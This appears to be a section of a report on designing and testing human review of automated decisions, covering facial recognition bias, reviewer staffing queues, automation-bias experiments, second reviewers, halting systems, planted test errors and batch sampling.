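Whether the result is statistically significant depends on what share of the people scanned are Black. If the software treats everyone alike and that share is half, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time, which is borderline by the usual standard. If the share is 40%, the figure is about 1%, and chance becomes a poor explanation. The force would need to know the ethnic make-up of the crowds to settle this. The 17 false alerts from 2026 could have helped, but the deployment list doesn't give anyone's ethnicity.

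A small sample can't show that the system is fair either, and tests with more false alerts show a pattern similar to the London figures. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes a 2023 test of NEC's software in which false alerts became more common at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, with a significant imbalance affecting Black people. The differences between groups were not significant at 0.6 and above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge.

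The National Physical Laboratory found a similar pattern in Corsight's software. At a threshold of 55, there were seven false alerts involving three volunteers, too few to reveal a difference. At 50, there were 21, and the difference was significant. With a list of 18,000, the expected false alert rate at this setting was one in 1,900 overall but about one in 375 for Black women. The overall rate meets the College of Policing's guideline, but the rate for Black women is well outside it. Only 60 Black women took part, so their rate is uncertain.

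With a list of 1,800, the laboratory rated the same setting as equitable because even the expected false-alert rate for Black women was within the guideline. The shorter list would produce fewer false alerts for every group, but Black women would still face far more than their share. A higher threshold likewise reduces false alerts but does not necessarily remove the disparity. Who is on the list can also contribute to it, since a passer-by is more likely to resemble someone of the same sex and ethnicity.

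### How many reviewers

The number of alerts determines how many reviewers are needed, but the average number isn't enough to plan with because alerts sometimes bunch together. A standard model, the M/M/c queue, accounts for this. It assumes that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times also vary randomly, and that c reviewers take alerts from one shared queue.

Take 60 alerts an hour, with an average of two minutes for each review. Multiplying one alert a minute by two minutes gives a workload, w, of 2, meaning that the alerts keep two reviewers busy on average. The chance that a new alert has to wait is:

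P = B ÷ (1 + w + w²/2! + … + w^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (w^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − w)

With three reviewers, B is 4 and the other terms add up to 5, so P is 4/9, or 44%. The average wait is P times the review time, divided by c − w. Here that is 4/9 of two minutes, or 53 seconds.

| Reviewers | Time spent reviewing | Average wait | Alerts waiting over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |
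| 3 | 67% | 53 seconds | 35% |
| 4 | 50% | 10 seconds | 11% |
| 5 | 40% | 2 seconds | 3% |

Two reviewers would fall behind, even though they appear to be enough, because they cannot make up the time they lose when no alerts arrive. Three can keep up, but the 53-second wait is long enough for someone walking at a normal pace to cover about 75 metres. That person may have turned a corner or boarded a train before a reviewer opens the alert. Four reviewers mostly solve this problem, but each has nothing to review for half the shift. Cutting this idle time to save money would lengthen the queue.

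Waiting times grow quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. If a lower threshold raises the number of alerts from 60 to 80 an hour, three reviewers have a third more work, but the average wait rises from 53 seconds to nearly five minutes. Most of the extra alerts would be false, and they would delay review of the correct ones.

Sharing a queue also reduces delays. When four reviewers in one control room handle alerts from any camera, the average delay is ten seconds. If each of them watched a separate camera with 15 alerts an hour, the average delay would be two minutes, because one reviewer could be overloaded while another had nothing to do. The disadvantage is that control room staff can see the person only on a screen.

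London's present deployments produce far fewer alerts than this example. They average about ten alerts each, and the one with the highest hourly rate, in Croydon on 16 April 2026, had about seven an hour. At London's current rate, cameras would have to scan about 97,000 faces an hour to produce 60 alerts, which would require a large network. The difficulty for today's operators is that false alerts are rare. In 2026 there was one for every 17 deployments, so an operator could work for weeks without seeing one.

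The model also underestimates the staff needed for live systems. A train or a football match can deliver a crowd all at once, so planners should use the busiest quarter of an hour rather than the daily average. They also need to decide what happens to an alert that waits too long. If it lapses, a case is missed. If officers act on it without review, there is no human check when the system is busiest.

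Cases in a batch can wait and be reviewed in any order because no decision takes effect until the batch is released. Eight hours of alerts at 60 an hour make 480 cases, or 16 hours of work. Two reviewers could finish them in one eight-hour day with no idle time, and one reviewer could finish them in two days.

The number of reviewers a batch needs is therefore the total hours of work divided by the hours each reviewer can work before the deadline. At 20 minutes each, the benefits agency's 5,750 flagged claims need about 1,900 hours, or 11 reviewers working 35-hour weeks for five weeks. If the agency has only five reviewers, it can delay the release, or release the unflagged claims and hold the rest. It could also tell staff to spend nine minutes on each claim, which would keep to the schedule but probably let more errors through. If a new batch of the same size arrives every month, even 11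 reviewers will fall further behind each month.

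## Designing the human check

Even when there are enough reviewers, whether they catch errors depends on their skill, what the screen shows them and whether they are free to reject the machine's output. In the model of expected harm, these factors determine d, the share of errors that reviewers catch before a decision takes effect. Psychologists have tested several of these factors, mostly by asking people to compare faces. Some of the software in these experiments is now old and some was only simulated, so the results are evidence about people, not about current systems.

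### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a human check must meet. As the EDPS summarises them:

- The system gives operators a way to step in and override its decisions.
- Operators have the information they need to understand and judge a decision.
- Operators have agency, which means that they are free in practice to override a decision when they should.
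- Operators have "fitting intentions", so they are trying to make the decisions fair and to respect people's rights.

All four are necessary, so a check that meets only three can still fail. The Polish advisers who used an algorithm to sort jobseekers had the power to override it but rarely did. They lacked training, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to judge. Managers discouraged overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A jobseeker's category did not have to be decided within seconds and could have waited for a proper review.

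The American health insurer Cigna didn't have to decide claims within seconds either. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that its software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for routine treatments and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after the treatment. This reply doesn't show that the doctors examined the claims, and patients whose claims are refused may still have to pay the bill.

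### Who reviews

Experience is a poor guide to who will review well. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with the people presenting them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and did no better than students on another face-matching test. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained.

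In a later experiment, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*) showed participants a passport applicant's photograph above eight similar faces that face search software had picked from more than a million passport pictures. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which face matched. The eight included an older photograph of the applicant half the time.

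The 24 passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work were right in 48.1% of cases, and 48 untrained people were right in 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%. The specialists chose the wrong face less often, but they overlooked the right one as often as the other two groups. Individual staff scored between 20% and 85%, and their scores were again not linked to length of service.

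An organisation should therefore choose reviewers by testing them on the task. The experiment doesn't show whether the specialists did better because of training or natural ability, and it included only seven of them. It may also make the job look easier than it is, because real passport fraud is much rarer than the experiment's one application in two, and people tend to miss things they seldom see.

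A skilled reviewer may still pursue the wrong goal. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and others received no recommendations.

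The research centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that professionals were as likely to follow the unfair system as the fair one. They didn't necessarily trust both systems, since the EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that they largely ignored the advice. Either way, they didn't filter out the biased recommendations. The EDPS adds that participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had spelled those interests out. So careful recruitment alone probably won't make the review work if an agency rewards staff for the number of cases they close, as Australia's did with the Robodebt notices.

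The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes defining the skills each role needs, training staff on known failures and periodically testing how staff decide without the system's help.

### What the reviewer sees

Even an uninformative label can change a reviewer's judgement. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343 who had correctly judged two easy pairs of celebrity faces. The volunteers compared 12 harder pairs on paper, with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label giving an earlier judgement, attributed to a computer or another person, that the pair showed the same person or different people. Each pair was labelled "same" in one version of the test and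 "different" in the other, so the labels gave no real clue to the answer.

| Label | Different people wrongly accepted as the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%. The volunteers could tell faces apart equally well with or without a label, but the label changed how much similarity they required before accepting a match, even though they had plenty of time.

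An operator who opens a live alert is like the volunteers who saw "same person", because the alert indicates a match. The software's influence may also be greatest when the image is worst. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found a stronger influence when the faces were masked.

The colour of the labels may also matter. In the 2020 experiment, "same" labels had a green background and "different" labels an orange one, so the result could reflect the words, the colours or both. A cautious designer would avoid green and red until the reviewer has decided.

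Explanations can help reviewers or mislead them. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants using a machine's recommendations. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. Other research found that simple explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard. A useful explanation probably gives the reviewer something to check. For example, an official can open the record behind "An employer reported £900 for June", whereas "income risk: high" only repeats the conclusion.

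Reviewers also need information that the machine didn't have. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Of these, 184 could adjust a recommendation before submitting it. They saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the statistical model had used, and adjusted 60% of the recommendations with large errors and 64% of those with small errors. Without other information, they had little chance of noticing which recommendations were badly wrong. In a benefits case, that information might come from a payslip or a phone call to the claimant.

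The EDPS checklist recommends plain-language reasons for each decision, a confidence score, override buttons that are easy to reach and a screen that hides sensitive data the reviewer doesn't need. But a high confidence score could sway the reviewer, as the labels did. Warning reviewers that the system can be wrong may counter this. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) support such warnings, although the participants were not experts and the medical task was simulated.

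### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to record it before revealing the machine's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people from Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave its own rating, which contradicted the statements in the third case.

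When the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the rating. The people who judged first then saw the AI's rating and could reconsider. After that, only 43.2% of them chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had confirmed or changed the AI's rating at the start. Most of the benefit of judging first had disappeared, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

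Judging first also had a drawback. When the AI was right, 63.2% of people who saw its rating first judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, confirmed the harm from seeing a wrong answer first. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's rating.

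The order therefore helps only if the first judgement is kept. The system should lock that judgement and compare it with the machine's, then send the case to another person if the two disagree, instead of asking the same reviewer to reconsider. Howard and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for forensic work, in which the examiner decides independently and a third party combines the results.

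It is hard to hide the software's answer from reviewers, because they usually see only the cases it has flagged. Removing the word "match" from a live alert changes little, since there would be no alert without a match. To hide the answer properly, an organisation has to mix in cases that the software did not flag. It can do this in a batch if it pays for the extra reviews, but in a live system the extra cases would delay the flagged ones.

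### How long the reviewer has

In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) had 80 students compare 200 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed different people. On-screen displays showed whether the students were keeping up with a target that varied between ten and two seconds per pair. The students were less accurate with targets of four or two seconds than with ten, and at two seconds they detected only 58% of the mismatched pairs.

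They also got worse at detecting mismatches as they went on, whether the targets were getting longer or shorter. They spotted 74% of the mismatches in the first 40 pairs but only 53% in the last 40. Their accuracy on matching pairs rose from 66% to 81% because they had become more inclined to answer "same". This happened within about 20 minutes of comparing faces. An operator who drifts this way will accept more false alerts.

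In the earlier experiments in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016), time pressure and repetition also both reduced accuracy. The point at which accuracy fell varied from eight seconds to two, so there is no single safe minimum time. Faces from a street camera may need longer than good photographs.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants said whether the faces matched, saw a simulated system's answer and then answered again. They had unlimited time to respond but couldn't look at the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

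| Viewing time | Correct without help | Correct after seeing the system's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | About 63% | 78% |
| 5 seconds | About 66% | 79% |
| 10 seconds | About 68% | 80% |

The system's answers led participants to correct their own mistakes 1,513 times and to abandon a right answer only 138 times. The answers helped most when participants had the least time. But participants also rejected many correct answers, so they would have done even better by accepting every answer the system gave.

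When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% after two seconds' viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten, relative to their first answers. The differences between these falls were not statistically significant. The experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, so it does not settle whether people accept more of a machine's mistakes when rushed. The participants were also untrained, while an operator who can keep watching the screen and send an officer to talk to the person has other ways to check the system's answer.

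The EDPS checklist proposes capping each shift's workload, giving operators no other tasks during oversight work and measuring reaction time. It also recommends rotating operators between tasks and giving them recovery time after high-stakes or distressing decisions. Rotation is sensible, but organisations should check that it works, since Fysh and Bindemann cite a study in which regular rest breaks didn't stop people getting worse at detecting impostors.

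### Whether a second person decides

When two people review a case, the second review may add little if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels attributed to a person swayed volunteers as much as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than a computer's. At British ports, the immigration officer's review of a match is more independent if that officer doesn't know what the police officer concluded.

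The rule for combining the two answers also matters. Volunteers who saw no label accepted 19% of false matches and 70% of true ones. This table starts from those rates and assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Rule for accepting a match | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 19% | 70% |
| Two reviewers both accept | 4% | 49% |
| Two reviewers, with a third deciding if they disagree | 9% | 78% |

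Requiring two people to agree stops most false matches, but it also rejects half of the true ones. Adding a third reviewer improves both figures compared with a single reviewer, but takes 2.3 to 2.4 reviews per case on average. The real gains will be smaller, because two faces that look alike to one reviewer often look alike to another. Earlier research cited by Howard and colleagues found that working in pairs helped, but pairs did no better than their stronger member or fell short of what independent errors would allow.

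Whether a double check is worthwhile also depends on the system's precision. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, five of them false. One reviewer with the volunteers' accuracy would stop about four of the false alerts and reject nearly 300 correct ones. If half the alerts were false, the same reviewer would stop 405 false ones and reject 150 correct ones. The volunteers judged deliberately difficult pairs, so a trained operator should reject fewer correct alerts. But when nearly all alerts are right, a reviewer who merely repeats the machine's comparison can easily do more harm than good. That person may be more useful checking what the machine can't, such as whether the warrant is still valid.

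The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. It also recommends a documented way to break ties and a record of how often reviewers agree. The AI Act requires two people to check some biometric identifications.

### What happens if nobody answers in time

The EDPS checklist covers reaction times but not what to do when a case goes unanswered. The designer has to decide this before launch by comparing the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of not acting.

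A live police alert should normally lapse if nobody reviews it in time, because an unreviewed stop does harm that nobody can undo. For a particularly dangerous suspect, the force may prefer to have an officer observe the person while someone finishes the review. In a batch, staff can hold the unreviewed case and release the others. If a claimant needs the money for rent, an advance payment may do less harm than a refusal or a longer wait.

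The default also affects an agency's incentive to employ enough reviewers. If every unanswered refusal stands, the agency saves money by being short of staff. Paying every unanswered claim gives it a reason to keep the queue short, but it will also lose more to fraud. Whatever the default, the log should record these cases as unanswered. If the agency counts them as approved by a reviewer, it will believe that its human check is working even though nobody has looked at them.

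Some organisations may prefer not to review decisions beforehand. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose bringing in human experts through an appeals process. This would focus the experts' time on disputed cases but leave errors uncorrected for people who don't appeal.

### Who can stop the whole system

Rejecting one wrong decision doesn't prevent the next one. The EDPS therefore recommends "stop-the-line" authority, a formal power for operators to pause or halt the entire system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. England's 2020 exam results show what can happen without such a power. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the regulator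 applied the algorithm.

Operators will find this power easier to use if the organisation agrees in advance what should trigger it. At the rates London recorded in 2026, only about one in 650 live facial recognition deployments would have two or more false alerts. Two false alerts in one deployment are therefore a good reason to pause and check the camera, the threshold and the watchlist.

For a batch, staff can check a random sample before release. An agency whose notices are normally wrong about 1% of the time could check 200 from each run and hold the whole run if seven or more were wrong. It would then hold fewer than one in 200 normal runs, but nearly nine in ten runs in which a fault had raised the error rate to 5%. Checking before release also avoids the EDPS's objection that sampling finds errors only after decisions have taken effect, which is a fair objection to sampling live decisions.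 A random sample can still miss a fault confined to a small group, so the agency should also take separate samples from groups likely to have unusual records, such as people with several jobs.

After stopping a system, the organisation has to find out why the fault happened before restarting it. The EDPS asks organisations to analyse the underlying cause instead of blaming the operator, and to reassess the human check whenever the system changes. A reviewer trained to spot the old version's mistakes may not recognise new ones.

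### The case against relying on human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments expect too much of reviewers. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 20 of which restricted fully automated decisions. He concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. He also argues that requiring a human check makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for its mistakes onto junior staff.

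Sele and Chugunova's experiment offers some support for both points. People chose an algorithm's recommendation over an equally accurate human's 66% of the time when they had to accept it unchanged. When they could adjust it, that share rose by seven percentage points. They were also more confident in the result, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that many providers of AI systems rely on human oversight to reduce risks, and warned that overseers may trust the output too much or miss mistakes.

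Well-designed review can still catch errors. The specialist examiners did much better than other passport staff, and in London in 2024–25, officers didn't stop four of the ten people whom the system falsely flagged. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong rating, though many of the others chose "medium" instead of the right answer. Most of the discouraging results come from untrained people with no more information than the machine, so they are weaker evidence about an official who can telephone a claimant or open a file.

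Green wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to obtain approval after a public review before using it. He doesn't propose leaving decisions to algorithms alone. His demand is reasonable because the same check can help in one system and do harm in another. The EDPS also accepts part of the criticism, saying that an organisation should fix a system before putting it into use if the system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

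For a system designer, the central question in this disagreement is what happens if the human check fails. If the algorithm would then do unacceptable harm, adding a reviewer is a weak justification for using it. If the algorithm already performs well and reviewers have independent evidence, they can correct some of the remaining errors. The organisation still needs to measure whether they do, for example by planting test errors and examining overrides.

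### One decision, designed for live use and for a batch

In this invented example, a benefits agency has to decide whether to reject a new claimant's identity because a photo taken on their phone doesn't seem to match their identity document. Software accepts clear matches and flags the rest.

In the live design, claimants wait in an app for an answer, and the software flags 60 of them an hour.

- Four reviewers share one queue and spend about two minutes on each case. The agency has chosen them by testing how well they compare faces, and moves them to other work during the shift.
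- The reviewer sees both pictures without a score or coloured label. Since everyone in the queue has failed the software's check, the reviewer can't judge blind, but must describe a specific difference before agreeing with it.
- The reviewer can accept the claimant, ask for a better photograph or offer an appointment, but can't reject the claim. A second official makes that decision after seeing the claimant and the original document.
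- If nobody opens the case within three minutes, the app offers an appointment on the next working day, and a small advance if the claimant urgently needs money. With four reviewers, this should happen about once every two hours.
- Any reviewer can pause the software. The shift supervisor must do so if the number of flagged cases doubles within a quarter of an hour. During a pause, all new claimants get an appointment.

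In the batch design, the agency collects 10,000 claims over a week. The software checks them on Monday morning and flags 300, and the agency sends its answers on Friday.

- Staff mix the 300 flagged claims with 300 that the software accepted, so that reviewers don't know its answer. Two people judge each pair of photographs separately, for about three minutes each, and a third decides if they disagree.
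- With disagreements in 40% of cases, this takes 72 hours. Five reviewers can finish by Thursday evening if each compares faces for no more than four hours a day.
- The system locks every judgement before revealing the software's answer. If the reviewers find a mismatch, an official writes to the claimant on Friday and asks for further proof. The agency doesn't reject anyone on the photographs alone.
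- If a case is still unreviewed on Thursday evening, staff hold it for up to a week and offer the claimant an advance. After that, a manager has to assign it to someone for a decision the same day.
- Any reviewer can ask for a halt, and the release manager holds the entire run if the software flags more than 400 claims. The manager also holds it if reviewers find an unusual number of mismatches among the claims that the software accepted.

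The batch design takes about 14 minutes of reviewing per flagged claim. The live design takes four minutes of paid time, including the time reviewers spend waiting, plus the cost of appointments. If most flagged claimants are genuine and a reviewer can recognise them from the photographs, they get an answer within minutes under the live design, and few need appointments. If the photographs are often too poor to judge, most claimants will need an appointment anyway, and the agency would do better to help them take a clearer picture before the software checks it.

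## Testing whether the human check works

An agency that sets up either of these reviews still doesn't know whether its reviewers catch mistakes, and it can't find out from published research. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed. Training reviewers or showing them confidence scores has helped in some studies but not in others. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations must assess human control continuously, because untested oversight may fail to protect people or even leave them worse off.

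### What to measure

The machine's output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes, the same four that *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out for airport staff who search bags for weapons. Two rates summarise them:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject. It is d in the model of expected harm.
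- The wrong rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject.

An organisation needs both, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

To calculate either rate, someone has to establish which outputs were wrong, using better evidence than the reviewer had. A payroll record can settle whether a claimant earned £900 in June, but it is harder to establish whether an output was unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example in which a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the minimum the system's provider has set for fairness. The employer's reviewer may disagree that this is unfair, and it is unclear whether the provider's standard binds them. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Unless the employer decides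 beforehand what counts as unfair, it can't tell whether the reviewer missed an error.

Very short response times can show that reviewers aren't checking decisions. Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds per medical claim, which is too little time to study one. A long response time is weaker evidence that a reviewer did check, since they may have been doing something else.

Agreement between independent reviewers is useful too, but the raw percentage can mislead. Two people who each approve 95% of cases at random will agree 90.5% of the time without reading any of them. If they agree on 92%, they are only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a fraction known as Cohen's kappa. Even high agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because both may trust the same faulty record.

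The EDPS checklist includes most of these measures. It suggests setting targets for error detection and override frequency and reporting the results regularly to management. It also includes internal audits of decision logs and an independent outside audit that covers the operators as well as the software.

### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Override frequency is the easiest of these figures to collect because the system already logs every override. In a hypothetical example, two offices each review 1,000 outputs and override 20.

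| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the machine | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers reject | 9 | 10 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers reject | 11 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Errors that reach people | 1 | 90 |

Two offices can have the same 2% override rate even if one has an accurate machine and attentive reviewers and the other has a poor machine and reviewers who miss nearly everything. A manager who sees only that rate can't tell the offices apart. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the machine may be bad or the reviewers may be rejecting good outputs.

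Overrides are still worth recording, and the EDPS wants organisations to analyse all of them. If one reviewer overrides 10% of cases and a colleague with similar cases overrides none, a manager should find out why. To calculate the catch rate, the organisation also has to check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, because those outputs contain the errors reviewers missed.

### When real errors are too few

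An accurate system may make too few real errors to measure how well reviewers catch them. In London, officers did not stop four of the ten people who were falsely flagged, an observed catch rate of 40%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 12% to 74% (the 95% confidence interval).

The figure also doesn't show whether a reviewer rejected those four alerts. An operator may have spotted the mistake on screen, or the person may have disappeared into the crowd before an officer arrived, in which case the human check didn't catch the mistake. Only a log of the operator's decision, written before anyone knew the outcome, can show which happened.

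More cases would narrow the interval. With 40 of 100 false alerts caught, it would run from about 30% to 50%. At its 2026 rate, the Metropolitan Police would need more than four years to collect 100 false alerts, and by then it would probably have changed its software and many of its staff.

### How airports plant test errors

Airports have the same problem, because hardly any passengers carry bombs. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts X-ray pictures of weapons into the stream of images that staff inspect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in the UK in January 2023, sets the rules for this.

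The system can add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag, or show an image of a fictional bag. An airport can use fictional bags only where the screener can't see the real ones, such as in a separate room. The screener must get no warning. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the planted image. The message must not cover the picture of the bag. A message also appears if the screener reports a threat when the system hasn't planted one, because the bag could contain a real weapon.

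Screeners log in individually, and the system keeps each person's results for at least 12 months. The airport can adjust how often test images appear. If it uses fictional bags, the image library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same bag twice within a year.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images looked. After correcting for the extra images of missed threats in this sample, they estimated that 34% of planted threats looked unrealistic. Some appeared to pass through another object, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the weapon among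 loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it inside a bag.

Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a score on planted images as the real catch rate. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on planted images also do better in certification tests. At many European airports, screeners whose scores are too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

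### Planting errors in decisions about people

The method also applies to other reviews. Unlike a baggage screener, who searches an image, a reviewer of automated decisions usually sees the machine's answer first, so a planted error should include a wrong answer from the machine, presented in the usual way.

Suppose a benefits agency reviews 300 proposed refusals a week, of which about 15 are wrong. It could run the test like this:

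1. Staff collect mistakes that the system has really made, such as confusing two people with the same name or counting one month's pay twice. They change the details so that nobody can recognise the claimant.
2. They build a complete file for each mistake, including whatever a reviewer would normally open. If reviewers usually telephone employers, someone has to answer the call.
3. They mark the files in a part of the system that reviewers can't see, and block them from the payment and letter systems. Before the first test, they confirm that an accepted test refusal produces no letter.
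4. They add about five files a week at random times, along with some invented refusals that are correct, to measure wrong rejections.
5. After each decision, the reviewer learns that the case was a test and what the right answer was. The system records the answer and the time it took.
6. Before releasing the week's decisions, a manager checks that every test file has come out and that no real case has gone with it.

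When testing live police alerts, the system must tell operators that an alert was a test as soon as they decide on it. The test alert must never reach officers on the street, who may otherwise stop somebody who resembles the picture. A test can also delay a real alert waiting behind it. The EDPS recommends regularly planting anomalies only where this doesn't harm operators' performance or affect individuals. A force could meet that condition by testing only at quiet times, but it wouldn't learn how operators perform in the busiest quarter of an hour, when mistakes are probably most likely. Adding an extra operator during tests at busy times would be safer.

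The number of planted errors determines how much the agency can learn:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |

The agency would need 20 weeks to plant 100 errors at five a week. A hundred is enough to judge the review as a whole, but if ten reviewers share the cases, each will have seen only about ten planted errors, which is too few to justify disciplining someone for missing two.

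### How planting changes behaviour

The agency could get its 100 results in one week, but wrong refusals would then make up 29% of the reviewers' cases, up from 5%, and people look for errors differently when they expect more of them.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied this with students who searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, they looked for two letters, each present in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then added 50 displays that each contained one of the two letters, and 80% of these had the same one. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the added displays.

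Planting errors can therefore improve a review as well as measure it, but perhaps only for the kinds of error that staff plant. Reviewers who often see planted cases of mistaken identity may get no better at noticing a withdrawn warrant. Case files are much more complex than the letters these students saw on a screen, so reviewers may generalise more than the students did. A test library should still cover every kind of error the organisation knows about, and staff should add new kinds as complaints reveal them.

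Planting more cases can also make people reject too many. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of searching simulated mammograms, 4% of which contained a tumour. In one, two students checked each image and another settled disagreements. In the other, one student did the first check, and the researchers added enough images with tumours to raise their share to 44%. Others then reviewed the answers. The students found more tumours with the added images, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Because the number of first checkers also changed, planting may not explain the whole increase. The evidence for more false alarms was weaker in an earlier experiment with letters that were easier to recognise.

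An organisation that plants errors only during an annual audit will probably measure reviewers when they are most suspicious. Planting a few errors throughout the year gives a fairer result because it tests reviewers under normal conditions. Once planting starts, the organisation should also track how often reviewers reject good outputs, and plant fewer errors if that rate rises.

### Sampling a batch before release

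Planted errors test the reviewers, while a random sample taken before release tests a particular batch. Manufacturers call this acceptance sampling.

If 1% of the notices in a large run are wrong, each notice picked at random has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that 300 in a row are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. So if staff check 300 and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Finding a few errors raises that limit:

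| Errors in a sample of 300 | The error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

For a large run, these limits depend on how many notices staff check and hardly at all on the size of the run, so a fixed number of checks is usually a better target than a fixed percentage. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. At that rate, staff would check 1,000 notices in a run of 10,000, and finding no errors would put the error rate below about 0.3%. In a run of 200, they would check only 20, and the error rate could still be as high as 13% even if they found no errors.

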